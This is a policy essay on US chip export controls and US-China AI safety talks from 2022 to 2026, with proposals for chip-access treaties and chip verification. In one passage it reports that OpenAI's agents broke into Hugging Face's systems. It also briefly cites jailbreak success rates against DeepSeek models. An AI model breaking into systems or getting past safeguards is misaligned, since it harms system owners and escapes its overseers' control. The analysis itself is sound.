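The Commerce Department issued its first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded a set processing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second test mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which stayed within the rules because they exchanged data more slowly than its restricted chips.

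On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test, and both chips needed a licence. Chinese companies had already bought many of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in January 2025, reported training one of them on 2,048 H800s. After the October 2023 change, Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them. In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips.

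President Biden's last major rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, was meant to stop chips reaching China through other countries. About 18 close partners could buy freely, most other countries could buy only up to a cap, and China and other adversaries remained barred. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

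The administration's policy on sales to China itself changed direction twice in 2025. In April it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant them, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the change was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Nvidia agreed in August to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25 per cent share. Washington was now trading looser controls for magnets and revenue, but there is no public sign that it asked China to limit its AI.

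Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in such data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Bletchley and Geneva

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips on 17 October 2023. The next day Xi Jinping, China's president, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for international cooperation on AI risks and opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold other countries back. Two weeks later, on 1 and 2 November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, who told the meeting that all countries,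 whatever their size, had an equal right to develop AI. China also signed the closing declaration, which warned that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It was therefore ready to discuss the dangers of AI within weeks of a tighter embargo, and it used the same occasions to object to the embargo.

On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should talk about AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side complained about the other in its account of the meeting. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) recorded American "concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its website, recorded Beijing's "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions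 and repression" in AI. According to the Chinese account, Beijing also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. The American account did not mention the UN.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese delegation, with support from the technical agencies, while the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations, and that Washington saw it as a channel for managing risk. If so, China's position on AI safety may depend on the state of those relations, as its missile promises did in the 1990s.

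Six days before the Geneva meeting, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to restrict exports of AI systems as well as chips. A Chinese specialist told China Daily that American "suppression and containment" had made dialogue harder. The meeting still took place. It produced no joint statement or project, but neither government had promised any.

### The nuclear talks that China suspended

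On 17 July 2024 China announced that it was suspending a separate set of talks with the United States, on nuclear arms control. Officials from both countries had met on 6 November 2023, and Washington wanted a second round. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China would "hold off" because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Liang reports in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024) that Washington had approved $360 million in drones and loitering munitions for the island a month earlier. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April. A State Department spokesman replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability".

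US arms sales to Taiwan at least gave Beijing a convenient occasion to suspend nuclear arms control talks, but they may not have been the only reason. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) points to the disappointing results of earlier meetings between US and Chinese specialists. China's arsenal was also growing from a much smaller base than America's, so Beijing had little to gain from talks that might lead to a ceiling.

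China never announced a comparable break over chips. Washington kept every chip control in place in the four months after Lin's statement, but Xi still agreed to a joint position on AI and nuclear weapons when he met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported the presidents' view that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

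The American and Chinese accounts otherwise differed on AI. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints them side by side. In the American version, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese version left out both points and referred to promoting "AI for good and for all". The only specific commitment in both texts was to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. That commitment required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to hand the decision to a machine and neither can check the other's promise.

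Xi raised the controls at the same meeting. He told Biden that "small yard, high fences", the American phrase for tight controls on a few technologies, was not how a major country should behave. He also named China's right to development as one of four red lines, alongside Taiwan. Although both were red lines, Beijing suspended talks over Taiwan but kept talking despite the controls.

One weakness of that comparison is that the chip dispute may have slowed the talks without either government saying so. The two governments agreed in August 2024 to hold a second AI meeting, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025, and neither has explained why.

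### Two years without official talks

The Geneva meeting remained the only official AI dialogue for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. The gap does not correspond well to changes in the chip controls. It began under Biden's rules, continued when Trump blocked the H20 in April 2025, and lasted through the relaxations of July and December.

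American indifference explains more. Geopolitechs describes the second Trump administration as lukewarm about an AI safety dialogue and much more interested in chips and computing power. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

In February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, state research bodies and laboratories that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. China also signed the summit's closing statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

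The network has no power to regulate companies, but interest in frontier AI safety has grown. The research group Concordia AI, cited in Thorbecke (2026), *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the subject rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Company practice lagged, as only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

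### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results listed 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, and did not mention AI. Four days after the visit ended, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

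Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the United States would set up a protocol with China to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". The protocol he described resembles an export pledge more than an arms limit. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up.

### What Beijing said before the September summit

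China had shown three positions by the time Xi travelled to Washington on 23 September 2026. First, its officials took the dangers of AI seriously, at least in public. The minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political system. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American developers were warning about.

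Anthropic said in June that slower AI development would probably be good, and OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for voluntary slowdowns until companies shared safety standards. Beijing also rejected US calls to slow down (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*) and called the proposal fearmongering (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

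The third position linked safety talks to the controls. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke reads this as a sign of official thinking, because American officials had justified blacklists and export controls in the name of national security. The account does not speak for the government and may have been testing the argument. But Xi had made a similar point in July, when he said he wanted AI "always under human control" and, in the same speech, opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He had used nearly the same phrase to Biden in Lima.

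Other governments have adopted the argument. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a large Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". It has made a similar complaint for years about nuclear suppliers, arguing that they apply their rules unequally.

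### Washington, September 2026

The first AI talks since Geneva took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Because the same officials were handling trade disputes and AI safety, China could easily have made progress on one depend on the other.

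The two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but no relief on chips. Their texts were almost identical but gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, which it had said both leaders agreed to use. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

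Neither text defined an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

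In public, then, the United States resisted limits more openly than China, the country it was denying the technology. Xi's words warrant some caution, because calling for human control committed him to nothing and let China look responsible beside a president who rejected regulation. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, went slightly further on 23 October. He called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), but he did not propose any rule.

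### Shenzhen, November 2026

China hosted the third summit three days after Washington announced the remote access rule. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the term meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation.

Bessent described the most specific result the next day, after returning from China. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself.

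If Bessent reported the conversation accurately, the understanding goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is one official's description, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Both armed forces could keep every system they have and still claim to comply.

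### The chips China did not take

Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, which could have brought China about 750,000 in total. None had shipped when Stan first reported on the licences, and in July 2026 an American trade official said very few had. Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

States denied technology earlier usually took what suppliers offered once the refusal ended, as India did with uranium after 2008. China had three reasons to hesitate over Nvidia's H20 chip. It wanted its own chipmakers to have the market. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the chip. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so Chinese companies could not count on the next delivery. These reasons help explain why relaxing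 the controls gave Washington so little influence over a government that was discouraging its companies from using the chip.

China's ability to supply itself is harder to judge. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, said in June 2025 that its best chip was a generation behind the American ones and that the company made up for it by linking many together. India had done much the same with the PARAM computer. Production also fell short. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that month that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In November 2026 Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's wish to build its own chips, and said the Chinese were "probably many years behind". Both Americans were defending the controls, but Ren, who had the opposite interest, also acknowledged that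 China's chips lagged.

The gap in models is much smaller. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in October. These percentages are a rough measure, because companies train models partly to do well on benchmarks and scores bunch together as they approach the maximum. The comparison also leaves out some of the strongest American models, which their developers keep private.

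Chinese companies trained some of their models on American chips that they had bought before the rules tightened or rented abroad, so the narrow gap between Chinese and American models does not prove that China can supply its own chips. The remote access rule restricts the rented supply and could widen the gap, which earlier rules did not keep from narrowing, but it is too recent to know whether it will.

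According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators broadly agree that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The history of centrifuges and of India's reactors gives this view some support, but a chip factory depends on far more specialised suppliers than either did, and the United States has restricted the machines that make chips as well as the chips themselves.

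### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

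The draft, which came three weeks after China agreed to a dialogue on AI risks, would let China deny technology to others. Unlike the American rule of November, it does not restrict remote use. It limits only exports, and China can change it without consulting anyone, so it is neither an arms limit nor an export pledge. It could, however, become the basis of an export pledge. In 1997 China turned a promise to Washington about nuclear exports into published rules with a control list. A government that already licenses exports of AI models would find it easier to promise to keep them from particular buyers.

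### What moved with the controls

China responded to US controls with export controls of its own, which it also used in bargaining. The day after the US restrictions of 2 December 2024, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms makers need. On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year.

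Chinese complaints and the drive for domestic chips also grew with the controls. Both would probably have existed anyway, as China had set targets in 2015 for making its own semiconductors. The controls made that policy more urgent and gave Chinese companies less choice about following it.

China's participation in AI talks did not consistently follow changes in US chip controls. It signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 days after one tightening and endorsed guardrails three days after another. Two relaxations in 2025 led to no talks. The May 2026 agreement came five months after Trump's offer of H200 chips, but China was refusing the chips, and the American side said nobody had brought up the controls. New fears about AI fit the timing better. Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed Bessent by May, and over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts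 AI models. Security Council delegates were still discussing the attack in September.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen and could hardly have cancelled Trump's visit over a chip rule, and both governments wanted to preserve a trade truce that expires in January 2027. Attending a meeting is also the easiest way to show willingness. Nobody knows whether the controls have made China less willing to accept a more demanding limit, such as a cap on computing power, inspections of data centres or a ban on certain military systems. Neither government has proposed one.

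## The argument over chip controls and AI safety agreements

Western writers on AI policy hold roughly five positions on how to use the chip controls in negotiations with China, ranging from tightening them until Beijing has to bargain, to lifting them as part of a treaty. Several cite the Cold War, and the earlier cases of technology denial support some of the arguments much better than others.

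### Pressure before agreement

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, then ran AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain American technology and will accept no real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He estimates that China is eight months behind and believes much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He therefore wants Washington to stop Chinese companies from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, or making their own with American machines, and to limit talks to safety. He expects that once China was far behind and afraid of American models, it would welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI, and would comply for fear of being caught.

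American officials and companies have made similar arguments. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. It also describes a policy memo in which Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, warned that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush products out with less testing. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it also has a commercial reason to want the controls.

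The Soviet Union in the 1980s is the best historical case for McGuire's plan. The embargo tightened and Moscow later accepted deep cuts in its missiles, although nobody has shown that the embargo led to the cuts. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms talks for weakening the Soviet Union. If Beijing has drawn that lesson, the Soviet case also gives China a reason to resist the plan.

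The missile talks of the 1970s count against McGuire's plan. Brezhnev rejected a freeze on MIRVs in 1973 and accepted a common ceiling the next year, when Soviet MIRVs were entering service. China denounced the test ban of 1963 before it had a bomb and signed a stricter one in 1996 after 45 tests. Each government refused limits while it was behind and expected to catch up, so McGuire's plan requires China to stop expecting to catch up. Washington reversed its policy on one Nvidia chip twice in 2025, which gave Beijing little reason to think the controls would last.

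The plan also assumes that the United States would still want an agreement once it was far ahead. In 1970 it led in MIRVs, and Nixon designed an offer so that Moscow would refuse it. A president with a two-year lead in AI would face the same temptation, and McGuire does not explain why that president would give up any of the lead. His view of verification is also hard to follow, because he calls any agreement reached now impossible to verify but expects a later one to hold because superior American models would help expose cheating. Better models might help analysts, but they would not get inspectors into a data centre.

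A widening gap could also make China less careful. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* warns that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. The Soviet Union responded to the American lead in MIRVs by building more of its own, which left both countries' missiles more exposed to a first strike.

### How much the chips can buy

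*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that chips are unlikely to remain a chokepoint because they are smuggled through third countries and Chinese developers make up for weaker hardware with more efficient software. It adds that countries also compete over how quickly they put AI to use, and smaller models are often good enough for that. Despite its title, the article says little about bargaining with Beijing. It recommends adding limits on access to models and cloud computing, which would deny China more than Washington does now.

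One of its examples is the phone that Huawei released in 2023 despite American controls. McGuire discussed this example in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He said AI chips are larger than phone chips and fail more often in manufacture. He expected Huawei to make about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip was about five times weaker than Nvidia's, and on Huawei's own plans the gap would grow to 17 times within two years. McGuire helped to design the controls, so he has a reason to stress how well they work, but his figures fit what Huawei's founder has admitted about the quality of its chips.

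A large American lead in chips is useful in a bargain only if China wants the chips. McGuire estimated that the H200 sales Trump approved could give China about as much computing power as its own factories make in a year, but Chinese customs blocked them. A government that turns down that much computing power to protect its chipmakers is unlikely to limit its AI to get it.

Yet looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September 2026. Beijing may want chipmaking machines more than chips, because the machines would help China make its own chips sooner. Or it may want Washington to stop treating it as an enemy, just as it seems to have valued the 1985 reactor agreement more than the reactors.

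### Keeping safety talks apart from trade

Other writers want to leave chip controls as they are and keep them out of AI safety talks. Thorbecke argues that governments should not trade chip access or tariff relief for promises about dangers that cross borders. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*), want narrow, stable talks that do not depend on the wider relationship. They blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting on Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who cared about chip controls. They suggest bringing in researchers who are close to government but outside it, and using Britain as a go-between when relations are bad.

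Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any "chips for safety" deal. His Carnegie Endowment colleague Matt Sheehan gives the best reason in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), where he points out that making AI safe is continuous work, which a government will do badly if it does it only as a concession. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake and tells the other enough to dispel its worst suspicions.

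MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that when Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, both already wanted people to keep control of the decision to use them. On this reading, the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so.

Sheehan's reasoning works well for testing and research but poorly for limits that require a government to give up something important. Few governments would cap their largest training runs or give up a military system unless a rival did the same. The Soviet Union is very unlikely to have scrapped 1,846 missiles alongside American cuts without a treaty. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and MacCarthy and Schonander would put off any talk of restrictions until the two sides trust each other more.

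History is mixed on whether arms talks can be kept separate from other disputes. Moscow kept the missile talks apart from Vietnam and trade, but China suspended talks over the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and over arms sales to Taiwan in 2024. Washington has not kept AI and trade apart either. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Bessent leads the American side of both the AI dialogue and the trade talks.

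### Different bodies for denial and dialogue

The blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* responds to Zilan Qian's argument that describing chip controls as a safety measure damages cooperation with Chinese researchers. It says the controls reduce danger by keeping powerful AI in fewer hands, but acknowledges that they clearly create winners and losers and that nobody should expect Chinese colleagues to support them. It adds that chip controls and safety cooperation can continue together because different organizations run them. The US government works on the controls, while METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, handle the cooperation.

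Unofficial contacts have survived. Thorbecke counts a dozen meetings between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China became American researchers' leading foreign partner on AI safety papers in 2017 and kept that place. But its complete figures stop in 2022, the year the chip controls began.

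Governments hardly separate chip controls from AI safety talks, as Bessent's two jobs show. Separation was not necessary in the Cold War either, since Reagan signed the INF treaty while his officials were enforcing COCOM's "no exceptions" rule. Keeping issues separate can even harm negotiations. The missile talks of the 1990s suffered because American delegations often could not discuss Taiwan, and Chinese officials who care most about chips may find a safety dialogue that excludes chips just as frustrating.

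The blog post admits that the controls hamper cooperation more than they need to. It suggests that Washington stop all chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power fairly freely, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The one advantage McGuire sees in renting is that an American company can cut off a customer, although it would first have to identify Chinese users behind front accounts. In November 2026, however, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres, AsiaOne reported. Beijing would also object to renting, because it would depend on the supplier as India depended on American fuel for Tarapur.

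### Releasing the controls inside an agreement

Another group would keep the controls for now and lift them only as part of a treaty. They argue that a government that gives up its advantage before signing has nothing left to offer, and that China would have less reason to stop racing if it had equal computing power.

Mallaby arrives at a similar proposal from the opposite starting point. According to Domino Theory, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would take effect only when models come close to causing global harm. The two countries would then govern computing power on equal terms, replacing the controls that Washington now imposes alone.

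This position addresses what China would receive besides limits on American AI, which McGuire leaves open. It also has the most support in the historical record. Argentina, Brazil, Iran and India all accepted inspections or limits in exchange for nuclear supplies or sanctions relief, although all four kept their own plants.

The Iranian case also shows the main weakness of such bargains. The United States left the 2015 agreement, to which China was also a party, while Iran was complying with it. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask what would stop a later president from restoring the chip controls. Washington has also begun to use its leverage for other purposes, loosening chip controls in 2025 in exchange for rare-earth magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue.

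### Chip access as a treaty benefit

The most developed plan for such a bargain is the "Secure Chips Agreement", which the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear equipment only to states that accept safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety rules for very large training runs and check that governments enforced them. Members could sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that the agency had certified. A state that failed certification could qualify later.

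Belfield thinks advanced chips suit this treatment better than nuclear goods do. Between 6 and 59 companies make each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. These sole suppliers are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. The agreement would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Buyers cannot easily stockpile these chips, because each generation is soon out of date, so suppliers could keep withdrawing access for years.

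He would build the system in four steps:

1. Give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry, beginning with reports from six companies.
2. Hold the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that goes missing, and audit owners at random.
3. Require security features on the chips themselves, such as a means of checking their location.
4. Refuse large quantities of chips to states outside the agency.

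Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China. He cites hostility between the American and Chinese governments, Chinese objections to the controls and Western fears of espionage. In its early years the agreement would therefore look to Beijing much like COCOM. Unlike COCOM, it would still offer a published standard that a denied state could meet.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that an AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty gives the United States and China each a veto on its executive council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, and monitor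 runs above 10²² FLOP. They would also restrict research that could produce much stronger AI, and refuse chips and chipmaking machines to states that did not join.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains | Checks on large training runs wherever its chips go | Assurance that China is not secretly building superintelligence |
| United States gives up | Sole control over who may buy | Its lead in AI |
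| China gains | A way to buy the best chips, if admitted | An equal veto, and an end to a race in which it is behind |
| China gives up | Large training runs without outside checks | The largest training runs, some research, and secrecy about its chips |
| States outside lose | Large supplies of the best chips | AI chips and the means of making them |

The draft treaty offers China much more than Belfield's plan does, so it requires far more of Washington. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

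Access to foreign chips is worth less to a country that can make its own. Belfield acknowledged that his agreement would encourage smuggling and home production, but in 2024 he thought that a Chinese supply chain was years, if not decades, away. If he was right, the offer of access will keep its value for some time, provided China wants it. Home production would also make the agreement harder to verify, because a registry of chips made in five friendly countries would not include Huawei's. Volpe found that offers to buy out enrichment plants work best before a state has built them. The same applies to chip production, and China has already built part of its supply chain.

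### Checking chips and training runs

Any of these bargains would need a way to catch cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American officials rely on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop Chinese companies from getting the same computing power through the cloud, but that the export rules provide none of these abilities. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods that governments could introduce within about a year. They group the methods by whether they help establish where a chip is, who is using it or what it is used for. They add that the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

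Location is the easiest of the three to check. An inspector's computer sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

It is much harder to tell what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues' proposal would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which is the kind of inspection that Coe and Vaynman found states most reluctant to accept. Both hospitals and armies use chips, and Vaynman and Volpe's survey found almost no agreements on technologies that are widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military.

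Denial makes the problem worse, because the suppliers would be asking China to trust tools they had built to enforce an embargo. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless another party kept approving their use. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in a chip that had no such feature. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop the checks together and in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a back door.

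### What rivals could safely share

The precedent usually cited for cooperation on safety is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone without authority from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs, although COCOM was then denying Moscow advanced electronics. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. The United States wanted nothing in return, because Americans were also safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a nuclear weapon.

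The United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks with China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between specialists, and concludes that American experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts before they need their help. Officials also feared that safer weapons would tempt Pakistan's army to keep them closer to launch. RAND sees a similar risk in AI, since China's armed forces would be more willing to use a more reliable system.

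Some safety methods also make models more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes them better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation by how far each could advance dangerous abilities, reveal secrets or give a rival the chance to do harm.

| Area | Main danger in sharing it | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or a rival hides a back door | Among the safer areas |
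| Shared protocols, such as incident reporting | States bend the standards to suit their own companies | Among the safer areas |
| Shared computers and software for safety research | A rival uses them to build stronger models | Riskier |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The tests reveal knowledge about weapons | Riskier |

RAND likewise prefers subjects with little technical content. It adds that Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required.

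Testing is the hardest case because many people want to start there. Singer calls it the first priority, and CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts misuse by non-state actors first, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Knight and Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise a test but not the prompts that break a model's safeguards or the biology behind a weapon. They cite US government research in which standard tricks for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Helping Chinese developers close that gap would also protect Americans.

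This kind of sharing does not limit anyone's weapons, and the coded locks left the Soviet arsenal as large as before. A closer precedent for an agreement is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping to advance arms control. Shared work on chip verification could do the same if the two governments later wanted limits.

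### Where the comparison with earlier controls breaks down

Software changes much faster than missiles do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Their treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored. Running at full speed, such a cluster performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time it would need to reach the banned threshold is

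10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 731 days. If the estimate holds, after n years the cluster could match the same model in 731 ÷ 3ⁿ days. That comes to 244 days after one year and only 27 after three. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restrict research as well. A limit of 1,320 missiles meant the same thing five years after the superpowers agreed on it.

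The missile talks also had an obvious unit to count, since both sides accepted the launcher as the unit and satellites could see silos. Computing power, by contrast, is only a rough guide to what an AI model can do, and Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Belfield warns that his own plans would be much less useful if AI progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of computing power.

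Private companies build the leading AI models, and they have trade secrets to protect. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect theirs. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American companies' business ties with China defeated a decade of tariffs and export controls. It argues that the prospects are better for AI, because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier, but predicts that the chance will pass as commercial networks grow.

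China is also a much stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was. Soviet factories struggled to use the technology they managed to buy or steal, while Chinese developers have built good models with far less computing power than their American rivals use. Washington therefore cannot count on its rival's economic weakness to prolong the effect of an embargo, as COCOM could.

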